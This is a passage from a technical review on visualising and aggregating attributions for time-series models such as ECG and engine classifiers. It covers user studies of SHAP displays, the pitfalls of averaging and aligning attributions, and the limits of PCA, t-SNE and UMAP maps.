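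The first experiment had 267 participants, recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the three displays, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each display. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four about positive and negative effects, and three about combined effects. The table shows an average participant's chance of answering correctly, calculated from the regression model that Collaris and colleagues fitted to the answers.

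| Display | Most important features | Positive or negative effect | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Bars and waterfalls did about equally well, and the small differences in the table are not significant. Force plots did worse, mainly on the first and third types of question, and participants also found them less informative. But the gap mostly disappeared when the force plot was the second display a person saw, perhaps because the first had taught them what to look for.

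Some features of the standard designs seemed likely to confuse people, such as waterfalls running from bottom to top and force plots putting positive effects on the left. In the second experiment, 279 new participants saw versions without them. The redesign did not notably improve correctness, although the evidence that force plots were worse was weaker. Their horizontal layout may also explain some of the difference, since the other two displays were vertical. Participants' visual skills and knowledge of AI made little difference to which display worked best.

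Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bars over waterfalls, because bars are simpler and work as well. Waterfalls can also mislead when the data is a time series. A waterfall of the running example, drawn in time order, would climb from 0.20 to 0.64 at step 5, fall to 0.29 at step 6 and return to 0.67 at step 7. The probability would seem to change as the measurements came in, although the model read all twelve at once.

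Bars were also hard to combine by eye. Even with just 12 bars, participants had only about an even chance of correctly answering the questions on combined effects. One of these questions was unusually strict, but leaving it out didn't change the main findings. If the total for a heartbeat matters, printing it is safer than expecting readers to add up the bars.

More worryingly, 91% of participants inferred from the bars that the predicted price would rise or fall if a feature increased. SHAP values alone aren't enough to determine this. Suppose a model's output is x(3 − x), the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output is 2, so x has an attribution of 2, but raising x to 2.5 lowers the output to 1.25. Similarly, a tall positive bar at step 5 doesn't mean that a higher measurement there would have raised the output further.

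### Bars with and without signs

Many attribution methods for time series return scores without signs. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how much readers lose without the signs, with 335 online participants, though again on tabular data. The three datasets covered wines, forest areas and adults' incomes. Each had five attributes, and a model predicted one of two labels.

One group saw signed attributions as red and blue bars, one colour for each label. A second group saw unsigned importance, and a third saw no explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues computed unsigned importance by replacing every negative attribution with zero. Taking absolute values instead would show step 6 of the running example as 0.35 rather than 0.

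The task was forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. In each of two rounds, participants practised on ten cases with feedback and then took a test. The table gives the share of correct answers when the explanation was visible during the test. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | No explanation | Unsigned importance | Signed attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
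| Forest cover | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Wine quality | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% |

In the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, signed attributions had an advantage over unsigned importance of 33 and 18 percentage points on two of the three datasets. On the third, the income data, the difference was not significant. The paper calls the advantage marginal, which fits only the income data. Unsigned importance was significantly better than no explanation only on that dataset.

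The high scores don't show that people understood the models, because with signed attributions the colour with the larger total usually matches the predicted label. In a preliminary study, 20 students thought aloud while doing the task, and all those who saw signed attributions ended up adding the bars to compare totals. When the explanation was hidden, the group trained with signed attributions scored only 56.6% on the forest data, slightly below the group that had never seen an explanation. It still scored 11 points higher than that group on the income data and 5 points higher on the wine data.

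People who saw unsigned importance had to work out the direction of each effect themselves, and they used a wider range of strategies. Some remembered from earlier cases which label an attribute favoured. Others looked for patterns in the importance bars and ignored the attributes' values, which is a mistake because importance depends on those values. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of these strategies to the online participants' answers and estimated that 22% to 35% of the test sessions with unsigned importance matched a strategy that ignored the explanation.

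A reader can add up five bars by eye, but a time series may have 500. The students often looked only at the largest bars and considered the small ones when the result seemed close. That shortcut could fail on a long series. If five steps have attributions of 0.1 and 400 others have −0.002, the tall bars add up to 0.5 and the barely visible ones to −0.8, so a reader who relies on the tall bars will get the sign of the total wrong.

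## Attributions over many samples

A figure that explains one prediction is weak evidence about the model. As Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Local Inspection*, one prediction can't show whether a pattern is typical of the model or the attribution method, or peculiar to that sample. Papers still often rely on one or two such figures. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* that most studies applying attribution methods to ECGs rest on single hand-picked examples.

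Hand-picking makes this worse. Suppose the pattern an author hopes to see occurs in 5% of samples. An author who looks through 50 random samples has a 92% chance of finding at least one example, and the published figure will look the same as it would if every sample had the pattern. Readers can seldom detect this. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that even an auditor with full access to the explanation procedure may be unable to tell whether counterfactuals were cherry-picked.

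A random draw is much stronger evidence. If 20 randomly chosen samples all show the pattern, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all samples have it. With a single random sample that shows the pattern, one can be 95% confident only that at least 5% of all samples have it.

### Two averages that mislead

Another option is to average the attributions at each time step over many samples and plot the result as a single curve. This can be worse than showing one sample, because the average may not resemble the curve for any individual sample.

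For a model that responds to a brief event whenever it happens, the attribution might be 1 at the time step of the event and 0 elsewhere. If there are fifty samples of fifty steps each, and the event falls at a different step in each sample, the average attribution is 0.02 at every step, because one sample has a 1 there and the other 49 have a 0. The flat curve suggests that the model relied slightly on the whole series, when it relied entirely on a single step in each sample.

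In a second dataset, half the samples have an attribution of +0.4 at a given step and the other half have −0.4. The average is zero, the same as for a step the model ignored.

| Summary at one step | Fifty spikes at different steps | Half +0.4, half −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 0 to 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
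| Largest absolute value | 1 | 0.4 |

The percentile band, which leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the values at each step, is useful in the second case but becomes a flat line in the first. A band of one standard deviation around the mean is no better in the first case, because it runs from −0.12 to 0.16 even though none of the attributions are negative.

Averaging absolute values solves the cancellation problem but not the problem of scattered spikes. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, calculate both kinds of average over n samples:

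signed score = |(1/n) Σ a[i,t]|

absolute score = (1/n) Σ |a[i,t]|

Here a[i,t] is the attribution of sample i at step t. By design, the signed score is lower for steps whose attributions vary in sign between samples, while the absolute score is high for steps with large attributions of either sign. Serramazza and colleagues keep only the steps or channels that score high on both, then train slower classifiers on these. On real datasets, this removed 80% to 90% of the data, and accuracy was comparable to that of models trained on all of it.

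Averages can find useful inputs, at least when the same steps or channels matter in most samples. But a step whose attributions have mixed signs may also be important, and an explanation shouldn't drop it. Plotting the signed and absolute scores together shows where signs are mixed. If the two scores are equal, the sign never varied. If the signed score is near zero and the absolute score is large, positive and negative attributions cancelled.

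Even the absolute score can hide cancellation if an earlier step averaged signed values. Serramazza and colleagues score a channel by first averaging its signed attributions over time within each sample. In the running example, this gives 0.05, while averaging the absolute values gives 0.11.

### Splitting by prediction and by correctness

Attributions often have opposite signs because the samples come from different classes. Suppose all the attributions explain the predicted probability that an engine is faulty. The measurement at step 5 may raise this probability by 0.4 in engines the model classifies as faulty and lower it by 0.4 in those it classifies as healthy. If the two groups are the same size, the joint average is zero, while separate averages show both effects. The samples should be grouped by predicted class, not true class, because the attributions explain the model's prediction.

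Correct and incorrect predictions can also have different causes. Say the model calls 100 engines faulty and is right about 90 of them. In those 90, the attribution is 0.4 at step 5 and 0 at step 30. In the ten false alarms, these values are swapped. The average over all 100 is 0.36 at step 5 and 0.04 at step 30, so step 30 looks like noise even though it caused every false alarm. Averaging the false alarms separately gives 0.4 at step 30.

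Studies often leave out the model's errors. Gumpfer and colleagues analyse only patients whom the model correctly identified as having a condition. Wagner and colleagues take the 100 ECGs with the highest predicted probability for each condition, since these show most clearly what the model has learned. Both choices are reasonable for that purpose, but the averaged attributions may not apply to errors or borderline cases.

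### Aligning on an event

Splitting doesn't help with the fifty spikes. If each spike coincides with some event in the signal, we can shift every sample so that the event falls at time zero before averaging. The average then has a single peak of 1 at time zero, as each sample does. The alignment has to be precise. If the detected event is equally likely to be off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 steps, the peak spreads over five steps, with a height of 0.2 at each.

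Aligning samples on their highest attribution before averaging them produces a peak even from pure noise. In fifty steps of noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest value is about 2.2 on average, so the aligned average would have a peak of about 2.2 at time zero and be close to zero everywhere else.

The event can also come from the model's output. *TimeSHAP* (2020) explains a model that takes sequences of events such as logins and transactions, and sets time zero at the first event for which the model makes a positive prediction. On average, that event accounted for 41% of the score and all the earlier ones for 59%. The event just before it contributed 0.06, less than its neighbours, because it was often a login. Events more than five places back had average contributions of around zero, which could mean that the model made little use of them or that positive and negative attributions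 cancelled.

### Heartbeats from many patients

ECGs suit alignment because they consist of repeated beats. A typical beat has a small bump (the P wave), a tall, narrow spike (the QRS complex, whose top is the R-peak), a nearly flat stretch (the ST segment) and a broader bump (the T wave). Wagner and colleagues aligned beats in two ways.

One way to align the heartbeats was to cut a window from 300 milliseconds before each R-peak to 500 milliseconds after it, in both the signal and the attributions. This preserves durations, but only the R-peaks line up exactly. The T wave comes earlier or later depending on the heart rate, and above 75 beats per minute the windows overlap.

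The other was to summarise the attributions by segment. A separate network estimates p[t,c,k], the probability that time step t in lead c belongs to segment k. There are 24 segments, some of them single points such as the R-peak. The attribution for a segment is a weighted average over time:

m[c,k] = Σ p[t,c,k] · a[t,c] / Σ p[t,c,k]

This turns every ECG into a table of 12 leads by 24 segments, whatever the heart rate, so patients can be compared. Using the probability that each step belongs to each segment works better than assigning the step to its most likely segment, which can make the shortest segments disappear.

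Gumpfer and colleagues instead stretch or compress every beat to 500 steps, which lines up both ends of the beats but distorts durations. A 200-millisecond interval takes up 100 steps at 60 beats per minute and 167 at 100 beats per minute. This matters because doctors diagnose atrioventricular block, one of the conditions in the study, from an interval longer than 200 milliseconds.

Wagner and colleagues trained a shallow network and a deep one on PTB-XL, a public dataset of 21,799 ECGs. They used saliency maps, which are unsigned, so attributions from different patients couldn't cancel. The table compares where the attributions were highest with what cardiologists look for. Leads V1 to V6 use electrodes on the chest, and the others use electrodes on the limbs.

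| Condition | What cardiologists look for | Highest attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened left ventricle | Tall R-peak in V5, deep S wave in V1 | R-peaks in V5, V1 and V6 |
| Complete left bundle branch block | QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds, typical shapes in V1 | R-peak in V1 |
| Past heart attack, front wall | Abnormal QRS complexes in V1 to V3 | V1 and V2, from the start of the QRS complex to the R-peak |
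| Past heart attack, lower wall | Long, deep Q waves in II, III and aVF | Q wave in aVL, II, aVF and III |

Wagner and colleagues describe this as the first quantitative evidence that such networks agree with cardiologists' decision rules. But the agreement is mostly about location. A high attribution at the R-peak doesn't show whether the network responded to the height, shape or width of the complex, and width is the main sign of bundle branch block. Wagner and colleagues needed a separate test, using examples of wide complexes, to show that both networks used width.

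The aligned attributions also contained information about subtypes. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise heart attacks from labels that didn't specify which wall of the heart was affected. Wagner and colleagues then clustered the attributions for 1,952 ECGs into two groups, which matched the front and lower walls with 90% accuracy. Clustering the signals gave 75% and clustering the network's hidden features gave 61%, compared with 64% for assigning every ECG to the more common wall. The clustering results are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the settings that best matched the known answers.

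Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a summary over beats misses changes from one beat to the next, such as an irregular rhythm. A network might use these changes.

Averaging over patients also doesn't remove the bias of an attribution method. To choose a method, Wagner and colleagues trained networks to predict the height of the P wave, the R-peak or the T wave. Three of the four methods they tried, including integrated gradients, gave the R-peak the highest attribution even when the network was predicting the height of the P or T wave. They report that only saliency maps passed the test for all three waves and both networks, but according to a caption in the same paper, all four methods were biased towards the QRS complex.

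Gumpfer and colleagues also used PTB-XL, comparing 13 attribution methods on four conditions. One was ischemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, which doctors following guidelines look for in the ST segment. One of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network layer by layer. For the same network and recordings, a common version of it put 4.6% of its positive attribution in the ST segment, while a variant that uses only the sign of each input, not its size, put 63.8% there. Random attribution would have put 38.1% there.

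The study measured agreement with guidelines, not faithfulness, so it doesn't prove that 63.8% is the right figure. But the two figures can't both describe the network correctly. The plain gradient, from which saliency maps come, placed only 32.8% in the ST segment, less than random numbers did, so Wagner and colleagues' choice may not be safe for every condition either. (The comparison isn't exact, because Gumpfer and colleagues counted only positive gradients.)

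Averaging over conditions can also hide such failures. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, ranked sixth of the 13 methods on average but second to last when Gumpfer and colleagues ranked each method by its worst condition.

### Bands for steps and bands for curves

Adding a percentile band to an aligned average shows how much the samples vary at each step, but not what a typical sample looks like. With the fifty unaligned spikes, the band from the 10th to the 90th percentile contains 98% of the values at every step but no complete sample, because each sample leaves the band at its spike.

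Epidemic forecasts have had the same problem. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an island where an outbreak will follow a known course but could start on any of several dates. All the simulated curves peak at more than 4,000 cases, yet the percentile bands suggest a peak of 2,000 to 3,000. In three sets of simulations for Denmark, 38%, 54% and 67% of the curves peaked above the 75th percentile for the day of the peak.

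Juul and colleagues recommend curve box plots, which rank whole curves instead of separate values:

1. Pick a few curves at random, for example ten, and mark the area between the lowest and highest of them at each step.
2. Give a point to every curve in the full set that stays inside this area from start to finish.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 100, and rank the curves by their points.
4. Shade the area spanned by the top half of the curves.

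*Visualization tools for uncertainty and sensitivity analyses on thermal-hydraulic transients* (2014) describes a related design that also draws the most central curve as a line and marks outliers in colour. A curve counts as an outlier if it still leaves the shaded area after widening that area in proportion to the area's height.

For the fifty spikes, a curve box plot would show the full height of 1, which the percentile band misses. But it would shade only a random 25 of the fifty steps, because no spike is more central than another. The samples therefore still need to be aligned, even with whole-curve bands.

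Confidence bands show how precisely the average is known, not how much the samples vary, so they narrow as the number of samples grows. In the dataset with attributions of +0.4 and −0.4, a 95% confidence band for the mean is about ±0.11 with 50 samples and ±0.011 with 5,000. The narrower band looks like strong evidence that the step had no effect, although every attribution is 0.4 away from zero.

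A confidence band can also apply either to each step separately or to the whole curve. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) explains, a band built from separate 95% intervals usually has much less than a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) calculates a chance of 63% to 68% for curves with eight points. Raising it to 95% required a band about 40% wider. The caption should state whether a band shows the spread of samples or the uncertainty of the average, and whether it applies to single steps or to the whole curve.

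### Histograms, and what they leave out

A band can also look the same for different distributions. It would run from −0.4 to 0.4 both for the split dataset and for attributions spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A histogram at each step distinguishes the two. Gumpfer and colleagues plot time within the beat horizontally and attribution vertically, with colour showing how often each value occurs. In such a plot, the split dataset would have two dark cells, at +0.4 and −0.4, with nothing between them.

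Their own histograms include only positive attributions, so they wouldn't show this. They also scale each sample to a range of 0 to 1 and drop values below 0.05. This makes patterns easy to compare, but a sample with tiny attributions looks the same as one with large ones.

Even complete histograms don't show which values occur together. Suppose that in one dataset, 25 samples have an attribution of 0.4 at step 5 only, and another 25 have 0.4 at step 7 only. In a second dataset, 25 samples have 0.4 at both steps and 25 have it at neither. Either step can influence the model alone in the first dataset, while the two always matter together in the second. The histograms are identical, with half the samples at 0.4 and half at zero for each step, so the reader needs the individual samples to tell the datasets apart.

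### Stacking single beats

Stacking individual beats as rows, aligned on the R-peak, can keep each one visible. Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) do this for the beats within one recording in *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, but they colour each time step by cluster rather than by attribution. They form 20 clusters by grouping time steps with similar activations, the numbers a network computes in its hidden layers. The colours are fainter where the cluster assignment is less certain.

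The clusters tended to match particular parts of the beat, although the network had never received labels for those parts. They also contained much of the information behind the diagnosis. A simple classifier given only how much of the recording each cluster took up was 87% accurate, compared with 86% for the network and 77% for a similar classifier using the raw signal. However, the cluster-based classifier found fewer of the abnormalities than the network, with a recall of 60% against 68%.

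The rows are especially useful for rare events. In one recording, three abnormal beats stood out because they had the colour of a cluster associated with conduction disorders. The recording was labelled "conduction disturbance", but the network classified it as normal, which Boubekki and colleagues consider understandable because most of its beats were normal. An average over the recording would have hidden the three beats. For example, if three of twelve beats have an attribution of 0.4 at the same point and the other nine have zero, the average is only 0.1.

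Two other apparent errors had questionable labels. Doctors had marked both ECGs as normal, but a later review found signs of heart disease in them. Samples that seem misclassified therefore need checking before anyone treats their average attribution as the cause of a model's mistakes.

A cluster groups time steps that the network represents in a similar way. It doesn't show whether they raised or lowered the output. Boubekki and colleagues compared the certainty of the clusters with Grad-CAM attributions and found that the two looked strikingly different, but couldn't explain how they were related.

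### Dense-pixel displays

DAVOTS, the system that Schlegel and Keim built for whole datasets, stacks samples instead of beats. It works with series that have a single channel, and builds the display as follows:

1. Each sample gets one row of pixels. From left to right, the row contains the signal, the activations of a chosen layer, the attributions and the model's prediction. A small histogram after each of the first three parts shows how its values are distributed.
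2. Signals and attributions get diverging colour scales, which for attributions have white in the middle. Histograms run from white to a dark colour, as do activations that can't be negative.
3. The user chooses whether to order the rows by signal, activations or attributions, and how to measure the distance between two samples.
4. Hierarchical clustering starts with every sample in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. With Ward's method, it picks the pair whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. With complete linkage, it picks the pair whose most distant members are closest.
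5. The order of the merges determines the order of the rows, so similar samples tend to end up next to each other.

When the rows are reordered, each sample's attributions, signal and prediction move together. Readers can therefore compare a block of similar attributions directly with the corresponding signals and predictions.

Schlegel and Keim tried DAVOTS on a network trained on FordA, a standard benchmark of engine recordings. When they ordered the rows by attribution, they saw patterns in the attributions and, in several places, matching patterns in the signals. They concluded that the ordering revealed parts of the signal relevant to the classification.

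Ordering by signal made the groups in the signals clearer, but the earlier attribution patterns faded or disappeared in one part of the display and became less prominent in another. When ordered by activations, some rows had patterns in all three kinds of data, while others showed little besides noise in the signals and attributions.

The difference between the first two orderings suggests that the attributions do not merely copy the signal. If they did, ordering by signal should have grouped them just as well. But Schlegel and Keim call these findings preliminary. They judged the patterns by eye, on one network and one dataset, and did not test their display with users, so other people may not see the same patterns.

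Clustering can also miss obvious patterns. Sorting the fifty spikes by position would produce a clear diagonal line, but hierarchical clustering has no basis for that order, because the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between any two samples is √2, whether their spikes are one step apart or forty. Correlation, another measure in DAVOTS, is also the same for every pair. Aligning the samples first would help here too.

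Clustering can also show groups that aren't there, because it puts similar rows together even in random data. A simple check is to shuffle the time steps separately within each row and cluster again. If similar blocks still appear, the original ones are not evidence of a shared pattern. The row order isn't unique either, since the two parts of any merged group can swap places without changing the clustering. A hundred samples therefore have 2^99 possible orders, and neighbouring rows may belong to quite different groups. A projection doesn't need a row order.

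### Rearranging a dense line

Cutting a long line into stacked panels might seem a good compromise between a crowded plot and a grid of pixels. Proma, Quadri and Rosen (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Line Chart Strategies for Mitigating Density of Temporal Data*, with 72 people recruited online. The data were three years of daily values for two share prices, the price of Bitcoin, crime in Baltimore and humidity in Delhi. Each chart showed a single series in one of four designs:

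- A standard line with every daily value.
- An aggregated line of monthly averages.
- A trellis, with one panel per year stacked vertically.
- A spiral, with time running outwards from the centre and one turn per year.

People reported seeing a trend about equally often with all four designs. They identified the type of trend correctly about as often with the aggregated line as with the standard one, but significantly less often with the trellis and the spiral. The trellis and the spiral did worse than the standard line even for the two series with a yearly cycle, which should have suited those designs. Proma and colleagues suggest that readers had to combine the trellis panels in their heads, and that many didn't know how to read a spiral.

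Participants also predicted whether the value would be higher, lower or the same a month later. Their answers were similar for the standard and aggregated lines but differed significantly for the other two designs, although participants felt no less confident with those. The paper concludes that aggregated lines supported more accurate predictions, but for this task it compared answers between designs rather than with the actual values a month later.

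In the last task, people divided an imaginary $100 between two companies, one shown with a standard line and the other with one of the alternatives. Their answers were scored on a scale where 1 meant investing only in the company with the standard line and 3 meant an equal split. When both prices rose at the same rate, the average was 2.92 for aggregated lines and 2.16 for trellises, so people favoured the company with the standard line over the one with the trellis. Spirals averaged 3.16, but the answers varied more.

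These results support using monthly averages to show broad trends in prices or crime. They provide little evidence about attributions, because no task involved finding an isolated peak or comparing the same point in different panels, and that comparison is the main reason to stack heartbeats. A monthly average would also hide most isolated peaks, since a single attribution of 0.3 in a month of zeros averages to 0.01.

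## Projections of attribution vectors

A dense-pixel display of 5,000 samples needs 5,000 rows of pixels, more than most screens have. A projection shrinks each sample to one point in a scatter plot, so thousands fit in a small figure. Making one takes five steps:

1. Compute attributions for every sample, with the same method, baseline and output. Each sample then has an attribution vector, a list with one number per time step and channel.
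2. Choose a measure of the distance between two vectors.
3. Run a method that places the samples on a plane and tries to preserve some aspect of these distances.
4. Colour each point by the model's prediction, or by whether the prediction was correct.
5. Pick out interesting points and open the signals and attributions behind them.

All the vectors in the map have to explain the same output. If each one explains whichever class the model predicted, the map shows a gap at the decision boundary even when the model changes smoothly there. For example, a two-class model might give two nearly identical inputs probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for the same class. The model uses the same evidence for both inputs, but each vector would be roughly the negative of the other.

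The usual distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences:

d(a, b) = √Σ (a[t] − b[t])²

By this measure, the running example is 0.66 from a sample with no attributions and 1.33 from a copy of itself with every sign flipped. Doubling every attribution also moves it by 0.66. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the vectors, so it ignores such changes in size and groups samples by pattern rather than strength. But it also treats the rounding errors in a sample with almost no attribution as a pattern.

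### Which distances on the map to trust

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear method, so each coordinate on the map is a weighted sum of the attributions. The weights are the same for every sample and are chosen to capture the most variation. Two points are at least as far apart in the full data as they are on the map, but points that are close together on the map may differ in a direction it leaves out. The axis labels should therefore show how much of the variation each axis captures. Plotting the weights against time also shows at which steps the samples differ.

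t-SNE and UMAP, the most popular alternatives, try to keep neighbours together. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that one sample is another's neighbour, using a different scale for each sample so that all of them have roughly the same number of neighbours. It then moves the points around until the probabilities on the map match as well as possible. UMAP links each sample to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points to fit those links. Neither method tries to preserve long distances.

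*Ptolemy* (2026), a system that maps data analyses with UMAP, ranks what a reader can infer from such a map. Nearness is the most reliable, and cluster membership follows from it. A large distance shows that two points are unrelated but not how unrelated they are, and position on the axes means nothing. Analysts often ignore these limits. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Many used them to judge the distances between clusters or their density, for which PCA is more suitable. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

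Even the clusters in a t-SNE map need checking, because a perfectly separated map can come from data with hardly any separation. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that adding the same amount to every squared distance between samples leaves the map unchanged. If the amount is large, all the samples end up almost equally far apart, yet the map still shows the original clusters.

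The two papers disagree about outliers. Jeon and colleagues recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding them, mainly because people did best with these methods in a user study. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show extreme outliers as extreme. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Both papers can be right, since telling whether a point lies outside a visible cluster is a different task from seeing how far away it really is. A safer way to find unusual attribution vectors is to calculate each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour in the full data, which requires no projection.

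### The 2023 workflow

Schlegel and colleagues published a system in 2023 that puts many such maps side by side. It adapts an idea from StrategyAtlas, which projects feature importance with UMAP to find groups of samples that a model handles in the same way. The system first automatically computes attributions with up to nine methods and ranks the methods with a perturbation test. It then draws a grid of scatter plots. The columns show the raw series, transformed versions such as its frequencies, the activations of the network's last layer, and the attributions from each method. The rows correspond to eight projection methods, including PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

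Hovering over a point highlights the same sample in every plot. Selecting the point opens its signal, where the user can drag measurements up or down and see whether the prediction changes. The system can also generate a counterfactual, using the sample's nearest neighbour in the dataset as a guide. It then adds the changed series to the maps, with a line from the old position to the new one.

All three use cases involve FordA, the benchmark of engine recordings, which has 500 time steps per sample and two classes.

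- **Exploring the data.** The raw series formed no useful groups. Their frequencies formed rough ones with a lot of overlap, the activations split by predicted class, and the attributions split further still.
- **Finding a decision boundary.** Schlegel and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one misclassified sample and one correctly classified sample. The misclassified one needed changes to a large part of the series, and the other only slight changes. Both moved from one cluster to the other, and they moved further on the attribution map than on the activation map. On the map of raw series they hardly moved.
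- **Explaining a misclassification.** Changing a few time steps corrected the prediction. The same changes did not correct it in a slightly more accurate network, although different ones did, so the two networks had probably learned different patterns.

The expert feedback came from two signal-processing engineers, who also helped define what the system should do. They were surprised by how clearly the attributions split by predicted class. When they opened a sample, they noticed that the attribution methods gave conflicting results. Changing single time steps with high attributions did not flip the prediction, but lowering a whole region around one such step did.

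This shows that two people with relevant knowledge could use a map to find a sample and test an idea about it. The engineers did not compare the system with a simpler one, and nobody measured whether their conclusions about the model were correct. Their surprise may also have been partly misplaced. If the method is additive, the baseline output is 0.5 and all the vectors explain the same class, the attributions sum to a positive number for every sample assigned to that class and to a negative number for every other sample. Some linear projection will then separate the predictions perfectly, whatever the model has learned.

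### Picking the tidiest map

Eight projection methods and this many columns give more than a hundred scatter plots, so the system scores them and hides or shrinks the lowest-scoring ones. The score combines the distance between class centres with the Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. It uses both the true labels and the model's predictions, but gives the predictions more weight.

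This selection can make a model look more orderly than it is. A map in which the classes overlap may be the accurate one, for example because the model relies on similar evidence for both, but users are least likely to see that map. Schlegel and colleagues argue that clusters are more trustworthy if several projection methods show them. That is a good test only if users can also see the maps without the clusters. Giving more weight to predictions also favours maps that place misclassified samples inside the cluster of the wrongly predicted class.

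Scores calculated from the map can also mislead. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) warns that a measure of class separation may look good even when one class is scattered over several clusters. It is better to choose the projection method in advance, calculate the separation from the full vectors, and report how many maps the analyst looked at.

### When only the timing differs

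The fifty spikes from the previous section are a problem here too, because any two of them are 1.41 apart in Euclidean distance, however large the shift, while each is only 1 away from a sample with no attribution. By this measure, an attribution that marks an event is closer to one that marks nothing than to one that marks the same event a step later.

Forecasters call this the double penalty. A forecast that puts a peak half an hour too early is penalized for both the false peak and the missed one, so a flat forecast can score better, as *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) explains. According to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), weather models trained on squared error learn to make unrealistically smooth predictions for the same reason.

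Signed attributions can make this sensitivity to shifts worse, because a shift can line up positive values with negative ones. Delaying the running example by one step moves it by 1.18, almost as far as reversing all its signs. Broad peaks are less sensitive. A block of five steps with attributions of 1 has to shift by three steps before it is further from the original than from the all-zero sample. But attributions for time series often consist of isolated points.

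The usual projection methods can't repair these distances. For the fifty spikes, PCA finds 49 equally important directions, so a two-dimensional map shows only about 4% of the variation. t-SNE still produces a map, but its layout depends on tiny differences in the distances. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1%, in ways chosen to disrupt the maps. With either t-SNE or UMAP, the resulting maps looked completely different from one another.

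The all-zero sample may distort the t-SNE map further, since it is the nearest neighbour of every spike. In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of 400 points that formed two clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained visible in the PCA map.

### Three repairs and their costs

Aligning the series on an event puts the spikes at the same step before distances are measured. This worked well for heartbeats, but Wagner and colleagues stress that their clustering depends on it and that many other kinds of data are hard to align. Alignment also removes information if the model uses the time of the event.

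Another way to get aligned samples is to create them. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that predict the activity of DNA sequences. The method typically makes 100,000 copies of one sequence, randomly mutates about 10% of the letters in each, computes attributions for all of them and clusters the results. Because every copy has the same length and order, each position means the same thing in all of them. One cluster revealed a single mutation that turned a gene-activating site into a repressing one. An older method, TF-MoDISco, clusters short pieces cut out of the attributions, so it doesn't need aligned sequences, but it loses the arrangement of the pieces. Clusters of mutated copies, however, describe the model's behaviour only around one sequence, not across a dataset.

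Elastic distances compare samples without aligning them first. The best known, dynamic time warping, lets one step in one series match several in the other and finds the matching with the smallest total difference. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) lists clustering with elastic distances among the common approaches for time series.

Other features, such as the largest attribution, the number of peaks, or all the attributions sorted by size, ignore timing entirely. The table compares Euclidean distance with one measure of each kind, for events away from the ends of the series.

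| Pair of samples | Euclidean | Time warping | Euclidean after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike, and the same spike one step later | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Spike, and the same spike forty steps later | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Spike, and no attribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spike, and a ten-step block of the same height around it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two adjacent spikes, and two spikes ten steps apart, starting at the same step | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

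Time warping solves the original problem but can't distinguish a single spike from a block that contributes ten times as much to the output. It also treats a shift of forty steps like a shift of one, unless the analyst limits how far steps can move. It is slow because each pair of 500-step samples takes 250,000 comparisons instead of 500, or about 218 billion for all pairs of the 1,320 samples in FordA's test set.

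Sorting keeps the size of the block but loses the spacing between spikes, so a model that compares neighbouring measurements looks the same as one that uses two distant events. Other features lose different information, and *Amortized Neural Clustering of Time Series based on Statistical Features* (2026) notes that it is hard to know in advance which will suit a given dataset. The channel averages that Serramazza and colleagues use are also features of this kind.

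### Groups, outliers and suspected shortcuts

These maps are useful for finding samples worth examining. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) recommend treating them as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests. In their own research, they have used such maps to find wrong labels, duplicated samples and clusters of retracted papers.

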